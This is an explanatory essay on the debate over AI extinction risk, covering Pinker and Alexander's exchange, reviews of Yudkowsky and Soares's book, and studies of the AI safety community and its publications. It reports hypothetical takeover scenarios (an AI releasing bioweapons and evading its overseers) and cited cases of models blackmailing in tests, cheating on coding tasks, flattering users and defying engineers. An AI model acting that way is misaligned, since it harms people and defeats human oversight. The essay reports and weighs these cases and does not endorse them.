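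Steven Pinker, a Harvard psychologist, opened his November 2026 essay *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* with the ending of *AI 2027* in which humanity loses. Very little of that ending is about computer science. In it, a superintelligent AI covers the prairies and icecaps with factories and solar panels. In mid-2030 it releases a dozen biological weapons in major cities, waits while they silently infect almost everyone, and then triggers them with a chemical spray. Drones kill the survivors in bunkers and submarines.

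| What has to be true | Knowledge that bears on it | Who in the debate has it |
|---|---|---|
| Companies can build an AI that outperforms people at nearly everything, and training leaves it with goals they did not choose | Machine learning | Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Hubinger, who are worried; LeCun and Kaplan, who are not |
| The AI can deceive or escape the people watching it | Computer security | Korman, who thinks the danger mundane |
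| It can make a germ that infects almost everyone before anyone notices | Biology and public health | None of the best-known speakers on either side |
| Governments let it run factories and drones, and cannot take them back | War, politics and institutions | Few of them, though Pinker has written a long history of violence |
| All of this together has a particular probability | Forecasting | Eli Lifland, a co-author of *AI 2027* with a strong record in forecasting competitions |

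The lower rows can matter as much as the first. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50 percent chance that a company builds superintelligence, a 40 percent chance that it would then act in ways that kill everyone unless people stopped it, and a 50 percent chance that people would fail to stop it. Multiplying these gives a 10 percent chance that AI kills everyone. If biologists and soldiers persuade this person, without any new information about AI, that the chance of failure is only 10 percent, that falls to 2 percent.

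In Yudkowsky and Soares's story, an AI releases a seemingly mild virus that causes hundreds of rare cancers, knowing that people will turn to the AI for cures. According to The Argument, they stress that this route is only an example, because a much cleverer opponent would find moves that no human had foreseen. That is a fair answer to critics who think a flaw in the virus scenario defeats the whole case. It also makes the claim very hard to check, because experts can't assess attacks that nobody has thought of. But biologists and soldiers could still estimate how much of the difficulty of killing everyone comes from a lack of ingenuity and how much from time, materials and distance, which ingenuity may not overcome.

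Forecasting is a separate skill, and many people doubt that anyone can apply it here. The economist and columnist Tim Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, mocked the habit of making up a number when there are too many considerations to keep in one's head. Ball similarly thought that Hubinger's figure seemed "plucked out of thin air". It is reasonable to state a degree of belief about something that can happen only once, as bookmakers do before every election. But people trust good forecasters because someone has scored them and found that the things they call 10 percent likely happen about one time in ten. No one can build such a record on extinction, though forecasters can build one on how fast AI improves. A good record on that should make us trust their forecasts about the speed of progress, but not about much else in the table.

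The critics don't do obviously better by this standard. Ball is a science writer and Pinker a psychologist, and neither has trained a large AI model or designed a vaccine. Their lack of technical experience hardly matters when they complain that a number has no visible basis, since any careful reader can check that, but it matters a good deal when they call the danger negligible. Calling extinction preposterous is as much a forecast as giving it a 10 percent chance, and it depends on the same biology, security and politics.

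### Pinker against Alexander

In September 2026 Scott Alexander challenged Pinker on X to a public debate. Pinker declined in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* (2026), saying such events reward "zingers and gotchas". He repeated that most doom scenarios are "preposterous", starting with the one in which an AI turns human bodies into paperclips. Alexander answered in October with *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* (2026), and Pinker replied with a long essay in November.

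Pinker accepts that AI is dangerous, but he distinguishes AI safety, which he supports, from AI doom. *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl* (Robbins, 2026), a satirical scorecard in Rand's voice, lists liability and payment for harm among his safeguards. According to the scorecard, Pinker and Alexander both think AI is dangerous and want governments to regulate it but not ban it, though it also describes Alexander as contemplating a permanent ban on minds smarter than ours if research on controlling them fails. The two argue mostly about what intelligence is and how much it can do.

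Pinker thinks people who predict doom treat intelligence as a quantity of power that runs from animals through dull and clever humans to an all-knowing machine. In his view, an intelligent system is a mechanism that solves some kinds of problem well and others badly, and however clever it is, it has to learn about the world by observation and experiment. Alexander replied that he needs no such theory. He argued that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 in the ordinary sense, that GPT-9 will be more intelligent than GPT-6, and that at some point an AI will pass humans. He added that abilities tend to rise together in animals and in AI, where the models best at translation are also best at writing sonnets and forecasting politics.

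Alexander then reviewed Pinker's record. In 2022 both joined an email argument about whether larger language models would keep improving. *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker Debate AI Scaling* recounts that Pinker, Gary Marcus and others were more impressed by GPT-3's blunders, such as failing to count three trophies on a table, while Alexander and Aaronson, a computer scientist, were more impressed by its abilities. Alexander predicted that GPT-4 and GPT-5 would get past such mistakes, and Pinker guessed they would not. In 2023 Pinker noted that AI could not work out that a person alive in the morning and the evening was also alive in the afternoon, and said he doubted it would "improve exponentially".

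Pinker was wrong about this. Alexander pointed out that an internal OpenAI model had recently solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. In late November, Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, wrote in *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026) that people had gone from chatbots to proving the Riemann hypothesis in two years. Any argument against extinction that depends on AI being unable to reason is now out of date. Anyone who repeatedly made such an argument and has not explained what went wrong deserves less weight.

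Pinker's point about experiments is stronger. Mathematicians can prove theorems without experiments, so AI's success in mathematics doesn't show that it can do without them in other fields. An AI would presumably have to test a germ designed to silently infect almost everyone, and tests take time and can reveal the plan. Hanania's article on diminishing returns to intelligence prompted an earlier email exchange with Pinker, which Hanania published in *Pinker on Alignment and Intelligence*. If those returns diminish quickly, an AI could be far better than people at mathematics and still lose a war against them.

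Alexander's step from GPT-6 to GPT-9 also falls well short of establishing extinction. It gets him an AI smarter than people, but he still needs that AI to have goals that conflict with human survival and be able to act on them. The blurb for Pinker's interview in *AI Doomsday Predictions Don’t Add Up* (Shermer, 2026) raises the question of whether greater intelligence brings a desire for power. The usual answer is that an AI could seek power without desiring it for its own sake, because power is useful for almost any long-term goal. Pinker would have to show either that AI will not have such goals or that it could not get the power. On the second point, according to Robbins, Pinker regards AI's dependence on chips and electricity that people supply as a kind of insurance, while Alexander expects people to hand over control of both. Whether they will is a question about companies and governments,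 so Pinker's training as a psychologist and Alexander's as a psychiatrist don't give either of them much of an advantage in answering it.

The essay is weaker on dates. Pinker wrote that Alexander puts the chance of extinction between one in five and one in three. He added that Alexander has given no date, but that the forecasters' most likely year was 2027, then six weeks away. But 2027 was their most likely year for superhuman AI to arrive, and in the passage Pinker quotes, people die in 2030. His complaint that such probabilities are "moods with decimal points" is fairer, though it would apply equally to very low probabilities.

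Alexander and Pinker quarrelled partly over manners. Alexander accused Pinker of spreading claims that people fear AI because they are men, or because they live unconventionally. Pinker said he had criticised ideas, not people. If Alexander's description is accurate, those claims have the same fault as believing Hinton because he won a Nobel Prize, since both judge a forecast by who made it.

### The reception of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*

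The security expert Bruce Schneier, the geneticist George Church and the former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke all recommended Yudkowsky and Soares's book before it came out. Between them they know about several of the subjects in the table. But publishers print only praise, and readers can't tell from a two-sentence blurb which steps of the argument an endorser has checked.

Kelsey Piper's mixed review in The Argument is more informative. She agrees with about half of what Yudkowsky and Soares believe and has argued with Yudkowsky about the other half for years. She found them "straightforwardly right" that people could not outwit a superintelligence with goals of its own, and said that people trying to contain one would be like five-year-olds planning to raid the cookies. She was less convinced that companies can't make an AI want what people want. Current models always answer "four"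 to two plus two but sometimes mistreat suicidal users, and she could not tell which case is the better guide to a superintelligence. She was uncertain about this before reading the book and remained so afterwards. She concluded that the book falls well short of proving its title, but also that no company should be trying to build superintelligence.

Hostile reviewers mostly complained about evidence. In *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You*, Chilson (2026), a lawyer and former chief technologist of the US Federal Trade Commission, called the thesis an extraordinary claim supported by a chain of thought experiments. Some people who take the danger seriously were also disappointed. William MacAskill, a founder of effective altruism, and Clara Collier, who edits the magazine *Asterisk*, both thought that Yudkowsky and Soares had not updated their case enough after a decade of progress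 in machine learning. Their criticism is harder to dismiss because both have clearly considered the argument.

Reviewers often called the book overconfident. One defender replied on the Effective Altruism Forum that Yudkowsky and Soares argue everyone would die, not that readers should be more than 90 percent sure of it. That distinction is valid, but the complaint is understandable because the book's title leaves out "probably".

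### The Mechanize essay and its readers

The most detailed attack came from inside the AI industry. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) answered critics of their company, Mechanize. They know the subject well, having worked at Epoch AI, a group that studies trends in AI, but their company gives them an obvious interest in the answer. Since no single text unites the AI safety community, they treated Yudkowsky and Soares's book as the closest thing to a standard case for doom.

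Yudkowsky and Soares compare training an AI to evolution. Natural selection favoured ancestors who left descendants, yet people ended up loving ice cream, which would have been hard to predict. They infer that companies can't predict what a trained AI will want either. Barnett and colleagues replied that natural selection can change only genes, which contain nothing an animal learns in its lifetime, while training adjusts every number in the AI's network directly. They think upbringing is a closer comparison, since a child who grows up where everyone condemns lending at interest will very probably condemn it too.

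This is a good objection to the analogy with evolution. But some children learn to say what their parents want to hear, and Yudkowsky and Soares worry that nobody could tell whether an AI had done the same. Barnett and colleagues compared this suspicion to fearing that a coworker who brings in cookies plans to poison everyone. The comparison is somewhat tilted in their favor, because people have thousands of years of experience with coworkers and none with superintelligence.

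Barnett and colleagues also reviewed the examples of misbehaviour that Yudkowsky and Soares list online, which include blackmail in tests, cheating on coding tasks, flattery and antisemitic rants. Yudkowsky and Soares see signs of "alien drives" in these examples, but Barnett and colleagues saw ordinary human vices that appear only rarely. A reader on the Effective Altruism Forum found this beside the point, since a single human who became superintelligent might well be a disaster too. In that reader's view, an AI's goals would only have to differ from everyone else's to pose the same danger.

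Barnett and colleagues' argument about timing is stronger. Yudkowsky and Soares think that engineers get only one try, because every test happens while the AI is too weak to win, and the first real trial comes when it is strong enough to do so. Barnett and colleagues answered that an AI can be far from helpless without being all-powerful. Microsoft, for example, would be hard to shut down but could not take over the world. They argued that AI will pass through a similar stage and that people can find and fix its faults along the way, as they did when models became far more controllable between GPT-1 and GPT-5.

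The later Hugging Face incident is evidence for both sides. The model acted against its engineers' instructions, so control has not improved as smoothly as the essay suggests. But it was also the kind of failure Barnett and colleagues predicted, one that people can survive and learn from. Their argument would be much weaker if such incidents kept getting worse after companies tried to fix the problem.

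Their title refers to another charge, that a theory with predictions only about future superintelligence is unfalsifiable in practice. One reader replied that some dangerous behaviour might appear only in very capable AI, so it is unreasonable to ask for evidence now. Both points could be right. If the danger would appear only late, the good behaviour of today's models is weak evidence of safety, but today's evidence also can't justify anything like Yudkowsky's 99.5 percent.

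### When criticism of one book reaches the wider case

Other readers disagreed about which argument Barnett and colleagues should have answered. One said they should have answered the best version from any source. Another replied that Yudkowsky and Soares might reject an improved version. The two eventually agreed that refuting the book would not refute the views of the AI safety community as a whole. A book reviewer can reasonably address only the book, but Barnett and colleagues set out to answer people who say their work is dangerous, so they need to address the best argument anyone has made.

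Nearly every version of the argument that AI could cause human extinction has the same few steps: AI becomes far more capable than people, its goals conflict with human survival, people who try to stop it fail, and nobody corrects the fault in time. An objection to one of these steps in the book therefore also applies to almost everyone else who is worried. Pinker's point about experiments casts doubt on whether AI could defeat people, so it counts against Bostrom and Alexander as much as against Yudkowsky. The argument from gradual progress, which suggests that people could correct the fault in time, applies just as widely, although many safety researchers already rely on it when they study and test today's models in the hope of correcting faults in time.

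An objection to something that only Yudkowsky and Soares believe does not apply to other versions of the argument for AI risk. Bostrom's version requires an AI whose goal leaves out something people care about, whether or not that goal is alien. In *Why am I not terrified of AI?*, Aaronson described the scenario in which tiny self-replicating robots turn everyone into goo as Yudkowsky's "Orthodox" one, and declined to endorse it fully. Showing that this scenario is impossible would refute the orthodox version but not the others. The same goes for complaints about parables or certainty. Alexander puts the chance of extinction at one in three at most, so proof that it isn't certain would not change his mind.

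Certainty matters for policy. Someone who thinks extinction is almost certain can easily argue for a worldwide ban, while someone who puts the risk at 5 percent has to weigh a ban against what AI might do for medicine. But a probability well below certainty can still justify drastic steps. The Argument explains Yudkowsky's view with the example of a plane that has an even chance of crashing, which any sensible person would ground before inspecting.

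The famous voices often disagree, so none of them could represent the rest. In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, Alexander reported that Daniel Kokotajlo, his co-author on *AI 2027*, puts the chance that AI kills everyone at about 80 percent, more than twice Alexander's own figure. Shapira's *What Dario Amodei Misses in The Adolescence* criticised the head of Anthropic for expecting superintelligence within a couple of years without seeing a significant chance of slaughter. In *Against Doom and Pause AI*, segyges opposed campaigns for a pause because they could hinder safety evaluations and research into how models work, which many worried researchers also want.

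They also disagree about what to do. Alexander wants to keep open a plan in which the more careful companies race ahead, build dangerous AI first and use their lead to make it safe, while Mowshowitz would rather see those companies' staff quit. Buterin has counted Alexander among his heroes since his own teens, but he wrote that the plan is much the same as openly trying to dominate the world with AI, however good its supporters' intentions. He claimed only medium confidence in this, and thought anyone more confident than that about where AI is going was "totally crazy".

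## Fieldwork and publication data: how the AI safety community forms its ideas

The best-known people in the AI risk debate disagree about probabilities and policies, but many have read the same books, written on the same forums and worked for organisations with the same funders. To find out how the AI safety community forms its ideas, some researchers have read its forums and job boards and interviewed its members. Others have counted papers and mapped co-authorship. Those who did fieldwork describe a close-knit group with a shared outlook, while those who counted papers describe a large and varied field in which extinction hardly comes up. Much of the difference comes from whom each study counts as working on AI safety.

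### The community that Ahmed and colleagues described

Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues at Princeton published the best-known study, *Field-building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety*, in 2024. They started in 2022, when the community was still fairly small. In a podcast interview, Overthink's *AI Safety with Shazeda Ahmed*, Ahmed said they began their search for people doing AI safety work with the FTX Future Fund, Sam Bankman-Fried's charitable fund. They then analysed career advice, web forums, forecasts, research papers and prize competitions. The study describes how the community works but does not measure how common any belief is among members.

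Ahmed and colleagues call the AI safety community an epistemic community, a network of people with shared assumptions, methods and recognised expertise that seeks to influence policy. The term is neutral, and political scientists have also used it for the atmospheric scientists who helped persuade governments to protect the ozone layer. Ahmed and colleagues wanted to understand the community's epistemic culture, or how it decides what counts as knowledge, when nobody can yet observe the thing it studies.

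They trace the AI safety community's ideas largely to effective altruism. Philosophers at Oxford started the movement, drawing on Peter Singer's argument that well-off people should do far more for the world's poor. Early followers gave to charities that handed out malaria nets or deworming pills, because a small donation could do a lot of good. Many of them came to AI through longtermism, the view that effects on the far future should weigh heavily, or most heavily, in decisions made now.

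Suppose 8 billion people are alive and another 800 billion will live later if humanity survives. Lowering the risk of extinction by one in a thousand then saves 8 million lives on average if only living people count, and 808 million if future people also count. Berkey, an early effective altruist, told 34th Street (2026), a student magazine, that global poverty becomes "a rounding error" if future people count. The magazine also credits longtermists with identifying biological threats as a major danger by 2014, well before COVID-19.

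Ahmed found that most newcomers had studied computer science, engineering, mathematics or physics, and some were philosophers. They read blogs and then a small canon of books, including Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, William MacAskill's *What We Owe the Future* and Toby Ord's *The Precipice*. Ahmed said that most of the people she interviewed were very earnest, and that some were neither effective altruists nor longtermists despite this shared reading. Some people wearing the movement's merchandise told her they only liked the community.

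### One idea in four places

The study describes four practices that hold the community together: online community-building, forecasting, writing research papers and running prize competitions. The idea that AI more capable than people may arrive soon appears in all four, so tracing it shows how they connect. Some of the examples below are more recent than the study.

A student might first hear about AI risk in a campus reading group or on a forum, then visit 80,000 Hours, a careers charity that grew out of effective altruism and ranks the world's problems by how important, tractable and neglected they are. The problem looks more urgent if superhuman AI is expected soon, and for years it also looked neglected because hardly anyone worked on it. The student can then use the charity's job board to find jobs at OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft or the British government. Ahmed thinks the problem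 can no longer be called neglected because so much money has since gone into it.

Forecasters put dates on the claim that advanced AI will arrive soon. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, compared the computing power available for AI with estimates for the human brain, and put even odds on transformative AI by about 2050. *AI 2027* gave a much earlier date, and 80,000 Hours made it the subject of the first video on a new channel, which brought the forecast to possible recruits. Some effective altruists complain that forecasters put invented numbers into a simple model and then present the alarming result as research.

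When researchers expect human-level AI to arrive also affects how they work. Jacob Hilton, who runs the nonprofit Alignment Research Center, told Transformer in *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* that someone expecting it within two years might think, "We can't be standing around writing." Many researchers therefore post their findings on LessWrong or its more selective offshoot, the AI Alignment Forum. Other members read and build on the work quickly, usually before anyone outside the community has reviewed it.

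In 2023 Open Philanthropy, which already believed AI was dangerous, ran an essay contest to inform its estimates of when human-level AI would arrive and how likely it was to end in catastrophe. The contest did not simply reward agreement, as several winners argued against the funder's view. One pointed out that interest rates showed no sign that investors expected such AI within thirty years, and another put the chance of AI deceiving its makers by default below 1 percent. A reader of *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI* contest asked whether any entry had changed a judge's mind. The question matters because paying critics is a poor sign of openness if their arguments never change the funder's estimates.

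When a career adviser, a forecaster, a researcher and a funder all say that superhuman AI is close, they may have picked up the opinion from one another, though a newcomer may think they each reached it independently. An idea that spreads this way can still be true. Alexander, who belongs to this community, was right about how far language models would improve, and Pinker, who is well outside it, was wrong.

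Fieldwork is good at showing such mechanisms, because a researcher can follow a person from a forum to a job or a number from a blog post to a grant application. It is much worse at showing influence on the public. Ahmed and colleagues wrote that members' jobs across the technology industry, universities and policy organisations ensure "their continued input into global discourse about AI". "Ensure" is too strong, because a job at a think tank only gives someone a chance to advise a senator, who may ignore the advice. Frazier (2024) observed in *The AI Safety Community Exists, But Its Impact Is Uncertain* that a group of American senators included a section on AI risks in their policy roadmap, but that the document drew attention for its focus on innovation.

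Polling is the closest thing to a direct route to the public in Ahmed's account. She said that the community has founded its own organisations to survey how many people think AI will kill everyone, and that it passes the results to journalists and policymakers. Measuring the effect would require tracing those figures into news stories and bills, and finding out whether reporters would have written about extinction without them.

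Studies of members also miss the people who left. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), an insider's set of interviews, acknowledged that everyone interviewed was at least somewhat convinced that AI is an existential risk. Such a sample excludes people who read *Superintelligence* in the same student groups, found it unconvincing and went into other work. Without data on them, researchers cannot tell whether the canon persuades most of its readers or mainly attracts people already inclined to agree.

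Ahmed openly criticizes the people she studies. She called their fears speculative and said institutions had fallen for "hype". Her account of how ideas circulate could be right even if she is wrong about AI, but a more sympathetic observer might have given more space to the arguments members have among themselves.

### The TESCREAL argument

Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres, a philosopher and former longtermist, give a much longer history of the same ideas. They coined the term TESCREAL while Torres was editing a series on eugenics for Truthdig, according to Truthdig's *What’s Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?* The letters stand for seven overlapping ideologies:

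- transhumanism, which wants to enhance human bodies and minds with technology;
- extropianism, which looks forward to many new kinds of posthuman mind, spread through space;
- singularitarianism, which expects superhuman intelligence fairly soon;
- cosmism, which is close to extropianism;
- rationalism, here the community around Yudkowsky that tries to reason and decide better;
- effective altruism;
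- longtermism.

Gebru and Torres start their argument with the eugenicists of early twentieth-century Britain and America, who ranked people by supposed intelligence and wanted to breed better ones. Julian Huxley, who popularised the word "transhumanism", was also president of the British Eugenics Society. Gebru and Torres argue that later movements kept the ambition to create superior beings, and that artificial general intelligence (AGI) is its latest form. In *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a summary from DAIR, the research institute Gebru founded, they conclude that racism, ableism and similar attitudes remain widespread in the movement to build AGI. They say its members talk about "safety" to avoid accountability for systems that harm marginalised people.

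Gebru and Torres's argument is mainly about people who want to build AGI. They extend it to those who fear AGI because they think both groups hope for much the same future. Yudkowsky wants to halt AI research and the investor Marc Andreessen wants to speed it up, but both think that minds need not be human and that AI will determine what happens next.

Silva and Oduro (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, used this history and the work of Sylvia Wynter to explain why AI safety research includes so little about racism. Wynter, a Jamaican theorist, argued that Western thought treats the white middle-class man as the model for all humanity. If so, people who set out to save "humanity" may overlook what happens to Black people. Silva and Oduro stated in advance which results would contradict this, then had language models sort the titles and abstracts of 69,290 papers from ten AI conferences held between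 2020 and 2025.

The number of safety papers rose from 34 in 2020 to 1,282 in 2025, when they outnumbered ethics papers for the first time. Of all 2,182 safety papers, eight mentioned race and none named Black communities. Only 11 percent mentioned any harm to people or social groups, compared with 78 percent of ethics papers.

The definitions produced some of this gap. Silva and Oduro told the model to classify papers on social bias in language models as ethics unless they treated bias mainly as a danger from advanced AI, which meant that few papers about race could count as safety. They acknowledged this and offered another measure that does not depend on the classification. Of 254 papers that focused on race, only three described racial harm as a safety problem. Some of the others had found that safety measures such as toxicity filters and alignment training, which teaches a model to behave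 as its makers want, harmed speakers of African American English. This is troubling because safety work caused the harm, and the researchers still published their findings as ethics.

Silva and Oduro's findings don't establish that eugenics is why AI safety papers neglect race, because they did not measure how often ordinary machine learning papers mention it. If papers on image compression neglect race just as completely, the habits of computer science would be a better explanation than the ancestry of AI safety.

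### What an idea's ancestry can show

One objection to the TESCREAL argument is that an idea's origins don't determine whether it is true. Ronald Fisher, who developed much of modern statistics, was a committed eugenicist, but people don't generally reject his methods for that reason. Concern about AI risk also has more respectable origins. Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* quotes a 1960 essay in which Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, warned that increasingly capable machines might come to dominate people.

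Brennan, in *The "TESCREAL" Bungle*, similarly complains that Torres treats everyone who holds one of the seven beliefs as if they held them all. An effective altruist may worry about AI and have no interest in settling space. Brennan thinks the label is useful in one respect, because it reveals assumptions that people in Silicon Valley share without noticing, much as Republicans and Democrats both take elections for granted. But Brennan says the real dispute is about facts, since someone who believes AI could kill everyone within thirty years will worry about it whether or not they accept longtermism.

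This seems right. On the arithmetic above, a one-in-a-thousand cut in the risk is worth 8 million lives, even without counting future people. Max Tegmark, a founder of the Future of Life Institute, told an interviewer who had asked about biometric surveillance that extinction was "not something in the very distant future". That argument concerns people alive now, so refuting longtermism would not refute it.

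The history can still help readers find assumptions that nobody has defended. Gebru and Torres argue that the community took from eugenicists the idea that intelligence is a single quantity by which all minds can be ranked. If members inherited that idea, they may never have argued for it properly. Pinker attacked the same idea without mentioning eugenics. His objection is the one that needs an answer, because it would count against the idea wherever it came from.

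History can also explain who decided which harms count as catastrophic. The safety policies of most leading AI companies set limits for weapons assistance, cyberattacks and loss of control, and Silva and Oduro found that most have no comparable limit for discrimination. Leaving it out may be reasonable, since discrimination doesn't threaten to kill everyone, but the choice depends on values as well as findings about risk, and people with other experiences might have chosen differently.

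### Criticism from inside

Members of the community have made some of the same complaints in milder terms. One is that if everybody starts from Bostrom and Yudkowsky, they are likely to make the same mistakes, and their agreement will be weak evidence that they are right. For example, Ben Garfinkel, a researcher at Oxford, argued that the classic case for a sudden leap in AI conflated a jump to human-level AI with a jump from there to superintelligence, which made a catastrophic leap seem more likely than the reasoning justified.

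*Ideas for improving epistemics in AI safety outreach* describes how people in reading groups can skim the texts, perhaps notice that they are confused, and go home believing the conclusion anyway. The post also considers whether this matters, since someone may do useful work without being able to defend the reasons for it. That may be true of an engineer who fixes a flaw in a model, but being unable to defend those reasons is more of a concern in someone who goes on to advise a minister.

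Every field has a canon, and nobody expects a biology student to work out evolution from scratch. But unlike biologists, AI safety researchers have not yet been able to test their books' claims about superintelligence on a real one, so errors in the early books could last longer. The complaint also exaggerates how much readers defer to the books. Many safety researchers know the classic arguments well and accept only parts of them.

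The other complaint is about where the research takes place. The Transformer article describes a parallel world of nonprofits, training programmes and forums, in which researchers in Berkeley, San Francisco and London often work, live and socialise with the people who fund or employ them. In such a circle, people can mistake a few funders' preferences for the state of knowledge. Transformer discloses that its own main funder is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, which also funds much AI safety work. Transformer therefore has little to gain from attacking the circle, which makes its criticism more credible.

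The AI safety community had good reasons to build outside universities. For years most academics considered the subject fringe. Naomi Saphra, who studies how language models work, said they regarded its advocates as they would "someone who's trying to recruit you to their religion". Training a leading model takes more than 100,000 specialised chips, which no computer science department can afford. Marius Hobbhahn, head of the nonprofit Apollo Research, pointed out that even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, which is a very long time in AI. Researchers could join AI companies instead, but these have become more restrictive. A former OpenAI employee described policy, communications and legal staff combing through drafts for anything unflattering.

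The arrangement has drawbacks. David Krueger, a professor in Montreal, asked researchers outside universities why they did not publish in the usual places. They told him that they already worked with everyone they wanted to reach, that they didn't know how to write such papers, and that they were busy. Academic specialists in language complained that newcomers to interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model, kept rediscovering known methods. Another group of researchers compared work on AI "scheming" with the ape language studies of fifty years ago, in which people who badly wanted to find language in chimpanzees saw more of it than was there. The group wanted more rigorous studies of scheming, and did not think the danger should be ignored.

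Independent checks of alignment research seem rare. In *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, Navaie (2026) coded ten alignment papers and found that none cited an independent replication or audit of its main claim, while nine discussed their remaining risks or uncertainties in some depth. A sample of ten papers coded by one person proves little about the field, but it suggests that alignment researchers are more willing to admit doubts than to have outsiders check their results.

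The view that the field avoids ordinary science is partly out of date. Silva and Oduro counted 1,255 safety papers from 2025 alone at the main conferences on machine learning and language, where outside reviewers decide which papers are accepted. Their count cannot show how many of the authors belong to the community that Ahmed studied.

### What the published research covers

In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) give the widest view of the field. They searched two large academic databases for work on AI or machine learning that also used words such as "safe", "robust" or "align", and followed references from eleven influential papers. They found 2,783 papers and kept 383 after reading the abstracts and then the full texts. They excluded papers that gave no clear safety motive or applied only to one narrow use.

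Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh sorted the papers into eight kinds of risk. The largest group dealt with noise and outliers, such as a classifier that fails when someone has mislabelled its training data. Other papers covered how to monitor a system, defend it against deliberate attacks or stop it from trying dangerous actions while it learns. The smallest group, "undesirable behavior", contains the work closest to the popular books, such as research on whether an AI would let people correct it. They conclude that AI safety continues the older engineering work of making aircraft and medicines safe. They worry that tying the field to extinction drives away useful researchers and misleads the public about what most of the work involves.

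That conclusion depends heavily on how the search was done. "Robust" is a common word in statistics, so the search could count a 2019 paper on mislabelled photographs as AI safety even if its author didn't see it that way. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh also stopped searching in November 2023 and left out forums, where much of the discussion of extinction takes place. Ahmed and colleagues had the opposite bias, because they started from a fund set up by effective altruists and so were bound to find effective altruists.

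| Study | Whom or what it treats as AI safety | Main finding |
|---|---|---|
| Ahmed and colleagues | People who share forums, funders and books | One community with its own values and methods |
| Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh | Mostly peer-reviewed papers on safe, robust or aligned AI | Eight kinds of risk, with faulty or unusual data the most common |
| Silva and Oduro | Papers on aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable AI | 28 of 2,182 papers on control, deception, dangerous abilities or biological risk |

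The figure of 28 surprised Silva and Oduro, given how often people in the field mention catastrophe when making their case to the public. But a paper's subject does not show why it was written. Most of the safety papers were about interpretability, alignment training or attacking models to find their faults, and people who fear extinction do all three kinds of work.

People also disagree about what "AI safety" should mean. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, consider a simple definition that counts any project aiming to prevent or reduce harm from AI, including a study of racial bias in hiring software. They argue that this definition conflicts with the way many safety researchers and organisations talk about their work. The definition matters because governments and companies give money and authority to whatever they call safety. *AI safety on whose terms?*, a 2023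 editorial in *Science*, observed that large companies were said to be investing in AI safety while cutting the "trust and safety" teams that dealt with harm from existing systems.

### Two camps, or a habit of counting two

Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, tried to measure how separate AI safety and AI ethics research are. They started with 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025 and kept the 6,442 that matched at least one of 216 keywords and that a language model judged relevant. These papers had 20,690 authors. About as many papers matched only safety keywords as matched only ethics keywords, and fewer than one in ten matched both.

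Roytburg and Miller then linked authors who had written together, leaving out anyone with a single paper. Of these ties, 83.1 percent were within one camp. Their figures imply that of every 100 ties, about 47 joined two safety authors, 36 joined two ethics authors and 17 joined one of each. If authors had paired up at random, about half of the ties would have been between camps. Only 5 percent of papers accounted for more than 85 percent of the connections between the fields, and removing the 400 best-connected authors raised the share of ties within a camp to 90.7 percent.

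In the same data, however, 51 percent of the 4,564 authors with at least two papers were "mixed", meaning that their work matched keywords from both lists. The published percentages are consistent with each other only if the calculation has no mixed group, so Roytburg and Miller seem to have left these authors out or assigned each of them to a side. The 83.1 percent therefore measures how separate two camps are once everyone counted has been placed in one. But the 51 percent probably exaggerates how much people cross over, since one stray keyword is enough to make an author mixed.

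Thorin Bristow, Luke Thorburn and Diana Acosta-Navas had already objected to this division in *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural* (2023). They argued that two opposed camps are an inaccurate model of how people think about AI, and that describing the debate this way encourages hostility between "us" and "them". A researcher may fear extinction and also want strict rules on police use of face recognition, or may doubt both the danger and the remedies. Such a researcher has no obvious side in a debate between safety and ethics, so a producer who wants one guest from each side will probably not invite them.

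The co-authorship gap remains despite their objection. People with overlapping views may still never write together because they trained in different departments and attend different conferences. They may differ more in method than in belief. *Studying People to Study AI* (Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 93 researchers in safety and ethics and interviewed 17, grouping them by type of work, such as technical research or governance, rather than by camp. Nearly everyone agreed that studies of real people provide valuable evidence about harm from AI, but technical researchers valued such studies less and worked across disciplines less often. Bo and colleagues recruited mainly through a conference meant to bring the two fields together, so researchers in these fields may well be more divided than the sample.

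Even on the community's own forums, people write about many kinds of risk. *From Paperclips to Bombs*, a computer analysis of forum discussions, found that attention moved towards more tangible dangers after the release of ChatGPT. It also found that the members who wrote about those dangers were mostly the same people who wrote about rogue superintelligence.

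## Counts of news coverage: who is quoted and which risks are reported

Few people outside the AI safety community read its forums, so its ideas reach the public mostly through journalists. Weiss-Blatt, Thierer and Barkley (2024) argued in *The AI Technopanic and Its Effects* that journalists favour the most frightening of those ideas. They wrote that existential risk "gets most of the attention, while other risks are downplayed", and they fear that this will lead governments to stifle useful technology with strict rules. Critics in AI ethics, who mostly want more regulation, make a similar complaint about coverage. Researchers can check these claims by counting how often the news covers each risk.

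### How a content analysis works

Researchers call such a count a content analysis. They pick some outlets and a period, collect the articles that mention AI, discard those that are about something else, and sort the rest into categories. They might list everyone an article quotes and where each of them works, or record which risks the article reports.

Each of these choices can change the answer. A search for "AI" also turns up stories about Air India, for example. Piper and Pearman (2026), in *The Many Morals of AI*, collected 48,201 articles from twelve English-language news organisations and kept only the 8,924 they judged to be about AI. Keeping the rest would have made mentions of extinction look much rarer, because most of those articles had little to do with AI.

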